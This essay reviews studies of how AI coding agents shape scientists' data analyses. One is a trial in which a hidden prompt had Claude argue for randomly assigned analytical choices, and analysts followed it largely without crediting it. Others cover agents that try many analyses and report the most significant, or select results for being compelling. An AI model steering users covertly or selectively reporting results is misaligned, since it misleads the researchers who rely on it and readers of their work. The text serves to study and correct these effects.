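*How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that people who delegate work to an agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports the most direct test of that assumption so far. The researchers ran the trial at Anthropic, which makes the agent they used.

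In one trial, 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service for farms. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running Opus 4.8. They used observational data to estimate the service's effect on productivity, with a confidence interval, and recommended either extending the service to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

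On the way to the recommendation they faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner lists three of them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per dollar of operating costs
- whether to compare farms' productivity levels, with adjustments, or to use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time
- which farms the assessment should cover

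For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes a hidden prompt that told the agent to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

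Such choices could easily decide the recommendation. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% and costs per hectare by 4%. Yield per dollar then rises by only about 1% (1.05 / 1.04 ≈ 1.01). The gain per hectare is above the board's threshold, but the gain per dollar is well below it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. This could mean that in about 72 of every 100 decisions, the analyst would have followed the agent whichever option it was randomly assigned to favour. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and the agent's option matched that choice by chance in 14. Herdagdelen and colleagues report the 72-point effect directly, along with three other effects they had planned to measure.

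| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | < 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that doesn't fit one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching after already taking a side | 53 points | < 0.001 |

The last row is the hardest to explain by indifference, because these analysts had already taken a side and were 53 percentage points more likely to abandon it if the agent disagreed than if it agreed.

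The agent's opinion about the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and the sample is small. If the result holds up, the agent influenced the recommendation mainly through the estimate, before the analyst started thinking about policy.

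Afterwards, participants could usually recall what they had chosen, and more than half felt the recommendation was more theirs than Claude's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A paper based on these answers would give good reasons for measuring yield per hectare, but it would probably have given equally good reasons for yield per dollar if the coin had landed the other way.

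凤凰网 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence. With 50 participants, though, the study could have detected only large differences between groups.

The trial has other weaknesses. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick. This hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it is a reason for caution about the results with borderline p-values. The participants also had no history with the cooperative and probably no strong opinions about how to measure its productivity. A scientist who has studied crop yields for ten years might be harder to sway.

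The agent also seems to have improved the quality of the work. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in the methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent. All 50 participants in the trial had an agent, so the random assignment doesn't show how fair this comparison is. But the large gap suggests that an analyst who gave up the agent to protect her own judgement might make more mistakes.

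### Checking published studies with ChatGPT

The choices in the farm trial were between reasonable options. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested how well people find actual errors. At seven events in 2024, they randomly divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a published social science study with its data and code. The organisers had already found coding errors in some of these studies, such as faulty merges, inconsistent sample restrictions and standard errors that didn't match those in the article.

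The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors and suggest two robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the AI-led teams, ChatGPT had to do the work, and members weren't allowed to read the article, code or data themselves.

| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
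| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Average time to reproduce, in minutes | 82 | 93 | 180 |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (ones that could affect the study's claims) as the human-only teams did. They found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could be due to chance, as could the difference in speed between the two groups.

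The result for major errors is less certain than it looks from the averages. Human-only teams varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.57 around the mean of 1.70, so a few teams must have found many errors. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.049 before adjustment and 0.006 after adjusting for factors such as the event, the software and the members' academic positions. When Brodeur and colleagues looked only at the errors they already knew about, the two groups missed similar shares.

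Human-only and AI-assisted teams found almost exactly the same number of errors in data preparation. Most of the overall gap between them came from errors in regressions and in copying results into the article. The estimates are imprecise, but they show no sign that ChatGPT made people worse at noticing a changed sample.

The study also used an earlier generation of AI, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Brodeur and colleagues call the performance of the AI-led teams a lower bound. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an analysis by Owen Queen and James Zou, which found that most findings about language models disappear or shrink within 15 months of publication. The 37% is almost certainly out of date. The finding that people search less thoroughly when they have an assistant could last longer because it is partly about people, but nobody has repeated the experiment with current models.

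### Does automation bias explain this?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Researchers have documented it in many fields, and expertise doesn't reliably protect against it. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

How much checking is enough depends on how long a check takes and what it can catch. Suppose 3 in 100 scripts return a wrong value without an error, and a careful 20-minute reading catches half of these. Reading all 100 takes about 33 hours and finds one or two errors. That is a poor use of time for rough exploratory plots, but worthwhile if one of the scripts is used to decide which treatment patients receive. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues avoid saying that scientists check too little.

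Their survey is consistent with automation bias in one respect, since people who trusted the tool more were also more confident in their checking. But it did not measure how many errors they accepted.

Brodeur and colleagues' results could mean that the AI-assisted teams relied on ChatGPT to find problems and stopped looking themselves, but they could equally mean that the teams lost time writing prompts. If overreliance were the cause, the AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT less should have found more errors, but they found fewer. That difference wasn't significant, and may only mean that some teams put less effort into everything.

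The farm trial is the hardest to fit to this question because the agent's advice was always defensible. Researchers who study overreliance usually test whether people accept wrong advice, as Herdagdelen and colleagues point out. Following a good argument isn't a failure of scrutiny, but it is worrying that most of these analysts would have followed the opposite argument just as readily.

The trial also varied only what the agent argued for, so it didn't test whether people would have resisted a confident human colleague any better. The Transmitter gives an example that doesn't involve AI. When researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses, experienced estate agents' valuations shifted towards those prices as much as students' did. The students admitted the price had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement. The analysts similarly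 gave their reasons without mentioning Claude.

Automation bias also doesn't describe a choice that nobody mentions. In the farm trial, the agent argued for its options, and participants could remember what they had chosen. But if line 40 of a script drops the blanks and the researcher never reads that far, she has received no advice to scrutinize, yet she follows the tool's choice every time.

### What nobody has measured

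We don't know how often scientists publish results that depend on a line of AI-written code they never examined. The survey recorded what people remembered doing. The teams in Brodeur and colleagues' study checked other researchers' code, and the agent in the farm trial pointed out the choices that participants made. None of these studies measured how many scientists noticed a wrong filter planted in code they had requested for their own research.

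There is also no good baseline, because none of these studies compared how the same people check code they wrote and code they accepted. Scientists may be more likely to notice a filter they wrote by hand, but they overlooked errors in their own code long before language models. In the immigration study, for example, the organisers checked 73 teams' scripts and found errors that the teams had missed.

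Evidence about agents is especially limited. Only seven of the 506 respondents in the 2025 survey named Claude Code as their main tool. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, draws on interviews with 17 scientists about what they want to verify when they use agents. This may differ from what they verify when a deadline is near.

Individual cases can't show how often scientists check the code they accept, because a scientist can only report such a case after somebody has found the error. The astronomer Paul Sutter, for example, described in August 2026 how he had presented faulty AI-coded work.

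## Where does the comparison with a flexible analyst fail?

The forking-paths argument applies even when nobody searches for a significant result on purpose. Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking", because researchers who know they didn't try many analyses can wrongly conclude that the problem doesn't affect them. A scientist who lets a model write her code can make the same mistake, because she didn't choose the filter or the regression and may have run only one script.

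Accepting a script is also a choice, and it can depend on the result. Suppose a researcher reads the code carefully when the result disappoints her and accepts it unread when the result is significant. In one disappointing script she finds a filter that drops the wrong people, corrects it and gets p = 0.03. The correction is right, but the significant scripts she never read may contain just as many mistakes, and correcting some of those might have removed the significance. She wrote almost no code and never went looking for significance, yet the results determined which analyses she reported.

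Jessica Hullman made an early version of the comparison in *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog. She asked readers to imagine that they know little statistics and can get help from a rule-based program, a human statistician or a language model in the statistician's role. The program's potential failures are the easiest to see, because someone can read its rules. The statistician and the model can both handle a much wider range of questions, and their advice may depend on when and how one asks. Hullman also argued that leaving everything to the human analyst is itself a design choice, and that it usually makes problems harder to find.

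Her post is a thought experiment, and she takes no firm position. One worry she mentions, a "lowest common denominator" analysis in which the model runs whatever is most popular, doesn't fit the forking-paths argument. Such a model may run the wrong test, but it doesn't pick the test for its result.

Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, makes the stronger claim that AI speeds up forking paths and hides them. A new specification takes seconds instead of hours, and the model's replies don't include a count of earlier ones. The conversation also makes each new version feel like a refinement, although it is another draw from the possible results. The point about earlier attempts is too broad, since results from one session normally stay in the model's input, but it does apply to a researcher who opens a new chat for every attempt.

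### Three ways to accept an analysis

Suppose a treatment has no effect, and every analysis tests for one at the 5% level. Suppose also that the tests are independent.

| What the researcher does | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the first analysis | 0.05 | 5% |
| Asks for one more if the first isn't significant | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 | 9.75% |
| Accepts the best of five that an agent tried | 1 − 0.95^5 | 22.6% |

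Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, confirmed the last two rates with two million simulated studies each. Real analyses overlap, which usually lowers the rates. For example, they took two reasonable tests of whether two versions of a drug are equivalent, each with a false-positive rate of about 5%. Using the second whenever the first failed raised the rate only to 5.87%.

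Michael Wiebe, an economics student whose letter opens *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, suspected that Gelman and Loken's main example was just ordinary multiple testing. The researcher who may ask for one more analysis shows how forking paths differ from multiple testing. Of 1,000 researchers who work this way on treatments without an effect, about 98 report a false positive, and 50 of those can truthfully say they ran only one analysis. But their p-values come from a procedure with nearly twice the stated error rate, because they would have run another analysis if the first result had not been significant.

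A researcher who always accepts an agent's first analysis and one who accepts its best of five both make one request and accept the one answer they get. But the false-positive rate is 5% for the first researcher and more than four times that for the second. A researcher therefore can't work out her error rate from her own behaviour, and needs to know what the tool did before it answered.

A reader can't tell from an agent's final code whether the agent chose the analysis using the same data it then tested. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulated trials of an employment programme, agents usually reported a significant finding although none of the effects was real. In a related test, the researchers took programs written by such agents and ran them on new datasets without effects. The programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The programs were sound tests, and the false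 positives came from using the same data to choose a test and to run it.

A model doesn't always switch to a significant analysis when it has the chance. Sun and colleagues gave three Claude models the results of two valid analyses of each drug study, a primary one and a backup. The instructions ranged from a fixed primary analysis to none at all, and one version added pressure from the sponsor. When only the backup was significant, Haiku 4.5 used it in 1 of 402 cases, Sonnet 5 in none of 750 and Opus 5 in none of 402. This is reassuring, but the models only chose between two results they were given and did not search for others.

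They also often left the decision to a person. Opus 5 did so in 198 of 200 cases where the two analyses disagreed and the instructions didn't name a primary one. The person then has one significant result and one nonsignificant result, and can herself choose an analysis based on its result.

### When the choice ignores the result

An analysis has forking paths only if a decision in it depends on the sample. Rubin (2017) gives the example of a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire if it lowers Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to the questions are related. She would therefore drop the question in some samples but not in others. If an assistant writes a line that always drops the question, and the researcher always accepts the first script, the analysis is the same for every sample. Her false-positive rate is then 5%, and the usual argument about researcher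 degrees of freedom doesn't apply.

This holds only if the code doesn't choose among tests. A script can contain a rule such as "check the assumptions, and use another test if they fail". Sun and colleagues simulated a survival trial with such a rule, fixed before any data existed. A diagnostic check determined which of two tests to run, each at a threshold of 0.04. The false-positive rate reached 5.54%, because the diagnostic used the same data as the tests and was correlated with their results. The excess is small, but it can occur even if neither the researcher nor the model has access to any results.

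The larger danger of always accepting the first analysis is that the code answers a different question from the one the analyst meant to ask. The line that deletes incomplete rows did this in the imaginary trial. Ashton gives an example in which no line of the code looks suspicious. Thirty school districts adopt a reading programme in 2023, the same year the state changes its reading test. An analyst asks a model to compare reading scores before and after. If the programme has no effect, but the new test is easier and raises the share of pupils rated proficient from 50% to 58%, the model reports a significant improvement of 8 percentage points, with all the usual diagnostics.

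Committing to the analysis in advance wouldn't protect against a constant bias, and neither would lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 if p is 0.0001.

### Choices the scientist doesn't know about

The subtitle of *False-Positive Psychology* identifies "undisclosed flexibility" as the problem. An obvious remedy is for researchers to report what they did, but they can only report choices they know about. If a scientist never reads the line of an AI-written script that averages two waves of a survey, she won't know to report the averaging.

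This makes the problem worse for readers of the paper, and journals' rules about AI probably won't solve it. Ashton cites He and Bu's analysis of 5.2 million papers, which found that only 0.1% of those published after 2023 explicitly disclosed AI use, although 70% of journals had a disclosure policy. Some of the papers without a disclosure presumably involved no AI. But even a statement that a model wrote the code wouldn't list the choices in it.

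The best reply is that people have never disclosed their choices very well. In Alizadeh and colleagues' comparison, the human teams ran about 1.8 times as many models as their registered plans implied, and the extra ones were undocumented robustness checks. On the football data, a reader could also recover fewer of the decisions in the code from human reports than from AI reports. *Code availability is not enough* (2026) suggests this is partly because authors leave out decisions they consider minor and expect the code to supply the details.

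Code specifies what the computer should do, but not what a decision means in the study. For example, a line that keeps only incomes above zero could be there to remove impossible values or to restrict the study to people who earn money. An author who wrote the line can usually say which she meant, but one who accepted it from a model has no reason of her own to give. She could ask a model for a reason, but it might justify the opposite choice just as plausibly. The analysts in the farm trial often justified their choices with arguments the agent had given them.

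Ashton also argues that a researcher who searches through specifications by traditional means must make an effort to leave no record, while prompting leaves none by default. This seems to overrate traditional practice, since a researcher who types commands into a console and saves only the last one also leaves no record of the search. An agent's log can be much more complete. The logs in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* contained all 100 models that each agent ran, whereas researchers who study human analysts typically see only the final model. A tool can therefore make the record better or worse than before, depending on whether anyone keeps the log.

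### Beliefs and incentives

Readers often discount findings that suit the people who report them, such as a drug company's trial of its own drug. This makes sense only if those people's hopes influenced the analysis. When a scientist has a model write her analysis code, her hopes can't explain a line that the model would also have written for a colleague who hoped for the opposite result, though her prompt still might.

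Gunsilius and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment in which agents received opposite beliefs about immigration. With Sonnet 4.6, the agents' z-statistics again differed in the direction of their beliefs, by 4.5 on average. With the newer Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the differences were 0.4 and 0.2 in the opposite direction.

GPT-6-Luna then received a more realistic request, in which a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank wanted the most compelling finding for a policy brief. The agent reported that where the share of immigrants was 10 percentage points higher, support for government help for the unemployed was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. The think tank was unlikely to want this result. The agent had run the same regression for six outcomes, all with negative estimates, and chose this one because "it has the clearest negative estimate". It led with this analysis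 in 13 of 20 runs, and in 11 of 20 runs with a similar request from the anti-immigration side.

The request for something compelling explains this choice better than either side's beliefs do. The agent selected for a clear result even when that result was unwelcome. A stated belief also did not lead Alizadeh and colleagues' agents towards the choices that Borjas and Breznau had linked to lower estimates among anti-immigration teams.

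This difference helps a field if the errors in its papers don't all favour its preferred theory, although laboratories that share a tool can still share its errors. An individual reader is worse off, because the authors' interests are no longer a good guide to the direction of the bias. The scientist may be worse off too, because if she examines her motives and finds them honest, she may conclude that the analysis is unbiased.

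The reply is that the researcher still has an incentive when she decides whether to accept the result, because she needs publications. Even with a neutral model, she can keep asking until she gets a result she can publish.

### Errors are not alternatives

The literature on forking paths is mostly about reasonable choices, whereas some of an AI model's suggestions are wrong. Gelman and Loken say that "good scientists" refine their hypotheses in light of the data, and they object only to the p-values that follow.

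Ashton describes a pay audit after a merger, in which the model compares employees with the same job title. A Senior Analyst in one of the old companies did the work of a Manager in the other, so the comparison is meaningless. The model's checks find no problem because they only confirm that the titles match. Ashton argues that this kind of mistake used to require someone with the skill to implement the method but not to check its assumptions, and that now anyone who can write a prompt can make it.

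Treating errors as alternatives makes a question look more uncertain than it is. Suppose ten scripts estimate the effect of a course on hourly wages. Seven give about $1, and three give about $5 because a faulty merge duplicated some high earners. Repairing the merge removes what looks like a serious disagreement between analysts. Balaji and colleagues cite a related criticism by Del Giudice and Gangestad, who argue that most multiverse analyses never justify the alternatives they include.

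For a single paper, an error is worse than a debatable choice, because disclosure doesn't correct a wrong number. But an error is also easier to deal with, because someone who finds it can correct it, whereas reasonable analysts may never agree on whether to measure trading volume in dollars or in shares.

Plain errors also seem to be getting rarer. In Gunsilius and colleagues' study of minimum wages, an AI reviewer judged 98.5% of GPT-6-Luna's analyses methodologically sound, and a second model's audit raised this to 99.5%. In the earlier experiment with stated beliefs, 86% of Sonnet 4.6's reports passed an AI review. The tasks differed, and AI reviewers can miss mistakes they would make themselves, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. If errors keep getting rarer, the comparison with a flexible analyst will fit better, because defensible choices will account for more of the differences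 between analyses.

People make plain errors too, so this difference is one of degree. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, AI-assisted teams detected fewer major errors than human-only teams, so a tool that makes fewer mistakes than people do could still leave more of them in the literature if its users stop looking for them.

### Rerunning the analyst

Gelman and Loken admit that it might seem unfair to criticise a paper for what its authors would have done with other data. They reply that anyone who reports a p-value has to accept being asked about this. But nobody can reliably answer that question about a human analyst, because even she can only say afterwards what she thinks she would have done.

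With a model, researchers can start again with the same request and different data. Gunsilius and colleagues did this with Card and Krueger's minimum-wage data. On the full data, from 410 fast-food restaurants, GPT-6-Luna estimated the minimum wage's effect on the number of employees, counting part-time staff as fractions and leaving out managers. The researchers then ran the model on 3,000 random samples of 150 restaurants each. It used the same analysis in 12.6% of the samples where that analysis gave a p-value at least as low as it had on the full data, and in 7.2% of the others.

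Agents could count employees in four main ways, and they chose each one at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it didn't. They still chose the count without managers 39% of the time when another count would have given a more significant result. A choice can therefore be partly a habit and partly a response to the results, and a single run on one dataset could not have separated the two.

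This addresses the weak point in Gelman and Loken's argument, which can't say how far off a p-value is. The answer depends on how strongly the choice follows the result. Suppose an agent reports a particular test with probability 1 − p and otherwise reports something else. It then reports a test with p = 0.01 almost always and one with p = 0.9 only a tenth of the time. If there is no effect, all p-values are equally likely, so it reports the test half the time. The chance that it reports the test and that p is below 0.05 is

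0.05 − 0.05²/2 = 0.04875

Dividing by one half gives 9.75%, the same rate as the researcher who asks for a second analysis. An agent with a weaker preference would have a rate closer to 5%. Researchers can estimate this preference for an agent by counting its choices, but nobody can measure it in a person.

An AI agent can be rerun, and this is the one difference from a human analyst that clearly makes the problem easier to study. Researchers can also change one instruction at a time, and Bertran and colleagues point out that studies with human analysts don't allow this kind of control. The blog post *Science is still persuasion* proposes a simpler check, in which readers use their own AI tools to try alternatives to a paper's analysis choices on the original data. That would show whether the result changes when a different choice is made. Rerunning the agent on other data tests something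 else, which is whether the result influenced the agent's choice.

Rerunning the agent on new data has limits. The agent must treat the data as real, but in early tests some agents noticed that a sample didn't match its description and spent part of the analysis trying to explain why. The agent may also recognise a famous dataset. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its runs, although disguising the data hardly changed its behaviour. Rerunning is harder still to use when the request is very open. In 19 of the 99 simulated employment trials, none of the 640 reruns chose the original analysis again.

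A measurement for one model also does not carry over to another. Sun and colleagues cite an older test in which replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised an agent's false-positive rate from 8.2% to 78%, against a target of 10%.

The most serious objection is that we can rerun the model but not the researcher using it. Suppose a model always writes the same first analysis and the same second one, and the researcher asks for the second only when the first disappoints her. Rerunning the model would not reveal this selection, because the researcher made it. The only evidence of what she would have done if the first result had been different is still her own account.

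### Where the comparison holds

The table covers the main ways of working when the true effect is zero.

| Way of working | Mechanism | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher always accepts the first script, whatever the result | Result-blind choice, with possible constant bias | No. The test keeps its 5% rate, but perhaps for a different question |
| The researcher accepts a script that picks a test after checking the data | Result-dependent choice, if the check is related to the result | Yes, though the effect may be small |
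| The researcher asks for another analysis if the first isn't significant | Result-dependent choice by the researcher | Yes, fully. The model only makes it faster |
| The researcher reads the code only when the result disappoints her | Result-dependent checking | Yes, even if every correction is right |
| An agent looks at the data and then runs one test | Forking paths inside the tool | Yes, and reruns can measure the effect |
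| An agent tries several analyses and reports the best | P-hacking by the tool | Yes for the error rate, but the researcher may not know about it and may not have wanted it |
| The researcher accepts code with a plain error | Error | No. The remedy is to correct it |

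## What can reveal or correct choices that nobody examined?

Most of the proposed remedies solve only one problem. A plan written in advance stops the results from influencing the analysis, but it doesn't show how much other analysts would disagree, and it preserves any line of code that answers the wrong question. In the imaginary trial where a script deletes patients who missed a visit, nobody selected the result, so correcting for selection wouldn't fix the error, and somebody would have to notice the deletion.

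### Plans that leave nothing for the model to fill in

Researchers who preregister a study file a dated plan before they see the results. This keeps the results from influencing their analytic choices only if the plan specifies those choices. A plan to "compare recovery rates in the two groups" leaves open which visit to use, how to handle missing outcomes and duplicate records, and which test to run. An AI model has to fill each of these gaps to produce a working script, and it may fill them differently next time. If a researcher dislikes the first result and requests a new script, she can get a different result and still truthfully report that she followed her plan.

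When a plan needs this much detail, it is easier to register the script itself. The researcher can give the model the column names and some invented rows, have it write and debug the whole analysis, and register the code along with the software versions. She then runs the script on the real data herself. She should still check that the script does what she intended, because a model can fail to follow even detailed instructions. In Keane's study of eye disease, Claude received a plan that excluded a certain variable, but several of its scripts included it.

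Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a careful version of this practice in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*. They studied how delays affect a program that plays a video game, and AI agents wrote their experiment and analysis scripts. Before each experiment, they froze a plan with numerical criteria for success and computed its hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the plan changes. They also tested every analysis script before using it on the results, running it on positive controls, which contain an effect the script should find, and negative controls, which contain none.

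For the imaginary trial, a negative control could be 1,000 invented patients with the same recovery rate in both groups. If all of them come to the follow-up visit, the faulty script passes. If patients who stay ill miss that visit more often in the treated group than in the other, the script calculates a benefit of about 7 percentage points, and the fault is obvious. A negative control can therefore expose a constant bias, but only if the researcher thought to include its cause in the invented data.

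A check fixed in advance exposed faulty code in one of Shin and colleagues' experiments. Before replaying 150 recorded games, they decided to trust the replay program only if it exactly reproduced at least 90% of them. It reproduced none. In 124 games, it counted more kills than shots because it didn't count shots fired while a button was held down. This error raised the apparent accuracy from between 81% and 88% in the recordings to about 99%. The replay program's self-test couldn't detect the error because it compared the program with another that followed the same rule for held buttons.

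This is a good example of what such checks can catch. It doesn't test how well they work, because no comparison group worked without them and nobody knows how many errors they missed.

### Waiting for the next model

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. A researcher who uses a language model to label data can get new labels in minutes, so she can try prompts until one produces labels that support her hypothesis, and then preregister that prompt.

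*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that a researcher register the prompt, the settings and a rule for which future models qualify, then use the first qualifying model released after the registration date. She can't tune the prompt to that model because it doesn't exist when she registers. The paper's template also covers details that an ordinary preregistration plan wouldn't need, such as what counts as an invalid answer and when to give up on a model that produces too many.

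They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written texts among 100 peer reviews from 2020, presumably all written by people. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when the later day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 set-ups on 20 models. When a set-up produced a false finding with one model, the finding disappeared with the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). In a separate experiment that they preregistered, six of seven false findings disappeared with the next model. A researcher who registered on a random day would have waited about two weeks on average for the next model.

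The diary result is less impressive than it looks. A set-up counted as producing a false finding if the model chose the later day at least 53% of the time, but with 100 diaries, chance alone can easily move that figure by 5 points. About a quarter of all usable combinations of model and set-up reached 53%. Set-ups that reached it with one model did so again with the next 27% of the time, so they were hardly more likely to reach it than any others. Most of these false findings therefore look like chance results with a particular model. Waiting for the next model would not expose a prompt that misled every model in the same direction.

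The study concerns data that a model produces, not analysis code. If a model writes code to analyze an existing dataset, a newer model might choose a different analysis, but any chance patterns in the sample would remain.

### Running many analyses instead of one

Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis in 2016. The researcher lists the reasonable options at each step of data preparation, builds a dataset for every combination, and runs the test on all of them. In the training course example, three choices with two options each give eight estimates. If all eight are between $0.80 and $1.20 an hour, it hardly matters which one the researcher would have picked. If the effect appears only after she drops people who left the course early, readers know which choice to argue about.

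Specification curve analysis, which Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson published in 2020, sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and shows the choices behind each one. It also includes a test of all the estimates together. The researcher randomly shuffles who took the course, reruns all eight specifications, and repeats this many times to see how often chance produces a median estimate at least as large as the real one. The test accounts for the overlap between specifications because they share data in every shuffle, just as they do in the real analysis.

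Both methods measure the spread of estimates directly, and they make selective reporting harder because readers see the alternatives. But they cover only the choices that somebody listed. If the script deletes incomplete rows while loading the file, before the options branch, all eight estimates can share the same bias.

Listing and programming the options for a multiverse analysis used to take a lot of work. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a blog post, Jessica Hullman describes giving Claude Code one of her own papers and asking for a multiverse analysis with little further guidance, which was much faster than doing the work herself. However, the variations she mentions concern the statistical model and its prior assumptions. If data preparation matters most, a multiverse like this can look thorough but miss the most important choices.

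Claude Code then summarised the results by the share that were significant. Hullman considers this share uninterpretable because specifications aren't random draws from anything. Suppose two of eight specifications give significant results. If the agent adds six slight variations of those two that are also significant, the share rises from 25% to 57% without any new evidence.

A simpler approach is to give an agent the same request several times. When Gao and Xiao asked whether trading volume had changed, 60% of the Claude agents measured dollars and 40% counted shares. Five runs would include both measures about 91% of the time, and the researcher would learn that her question was ambiguous. But 34 of the 35 Codex agents counted shares, so five runs of Codex would include any other measure only about 13% of the time.

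### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

A p-value compares a result with what the same analysis would give in other samples. The m-value, short for multiverse value, compares it with what other acceptable analyses would give on the same data. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* defines it by taking the share of analyses with results at or below the reported one and the share at or above it, and doubling the smaller:

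m = 2 × min(share at or below, share at or above)

If 15 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, m is 0.03.

A procedure called Agentic Bootstrap produces the large collection of analyses that this requires. A language model first writes descriptions of researchers with opposite beliefs and of one with no stated belief. Agents given these descriptions then work as in the belief experiment, but the procedure keeps every specification that passes the review, not just each agent's preferred one. For the question about immigration and social programmes, it kept 4,392 of more than 6,000 specifications and cost about $100.

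The middle 95% of these analyses had z-statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, so acceptable analyses of the same data could give a strongly negative or a significantly positive result. The corresponding range of effect sizes was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou then compared 897 estimates by 42 human teams with this collection. Of the human estimates, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams' analyses were random draws from the collection. Among statistically significant estimates, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

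Another explanation is that people and agents analyse data differently. About 20% of the human estimates came from types of model that the agents never used. In the finance experiments, for example, every Claude agent fitted a linear trend, but most human teams didn't. An ordinary human analysis could therefore have a very low m-value when compared with a collection of such agents' analyses, even if nobody had selected it for its result. A mistake that all the agents made would also look typical.

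One reply to this objection is that Agentic Bootstrap tells its agents to vary the outcome, the sample, the adjustment variables and four other kinds of choice, so it should find more variety than a collection of main results. Another is that when Miao, Pritchard and Zou built a second collection with Codex, it agreed with the first on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human estimates. This shows that the m-values don't depend much on which of the two models supplies the analyses, but it doesn't rule out habits that both models share, such as leaving outliers alone.

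The choice of simulated researchers also affects which results look unusual. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views could add many negative estimates to the collection. A previously unusual negative result would then look normal, although neither the data nor the analysis had changed. Miao, Pritchard and Zou accept that the m-value depends on the model, the prompts and the simulated beliefs, and say that researchers have to report all three.

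An m-value can help readers see whether a result depends on an unusual choice, but it doesn't show whether the result is correct. If most analysts delete the patients who missed a visit and one analyst finds out what happened to them, the better analysis may well have the lower m-value.

### Correcting a p-value by rerunning the agent

The replay correction by Gunsilius and colleagues keeps the request fixed and changes the data. It addresses result-dependent choice by the agent and works as follows:

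1. An agent analyses the full dataset. The researcher saves its final program and the p-value, here called u.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples and runs the saved program on each. This is cheap because it doesn't involve the agent.
3. She sorts the subsamples into favourable ones, where the program gives a p-value of u or lower, and all others.
4. She gives fresh copies of the agent the original request and subsamples from both groups. Each copy chooses its own analysis, describes it, and only then compares it with the original.
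5. She calculates how often the copies chose the original analysis in each group and uses these two rates to correct u.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose there is no effect, and let S mean that the agent selects this analysis. A reader sees the p-value only when S happens, so the relevant probability is

Pr(p ≤ u | S) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(S | p ≤ u) / Pr(S)

If the test is valid when fixed in advance, Pr(p ≤ u) is just u. The remaining ratio is the **selection multiplier**:

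λ = Pr(S | p ≤ u) / Pr(S)

The corrected p-value is therefore u × λ. If the agent ignores the results, λ is 1 and nothing changes.

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03 and is twice as likely to choose its analysis when the p-value is that low as it is overall. Then λ = 2, and the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06. To see why, imagine 10,000 datasets without an effect. In 300 of them, the analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower. If the agent chooses the analysis in 20% of those 300 and in 10% of all datasets, it reports the analysis 1,000 times, and 60 of those reports, or 6%, have a p-value of 0.03 or lower.

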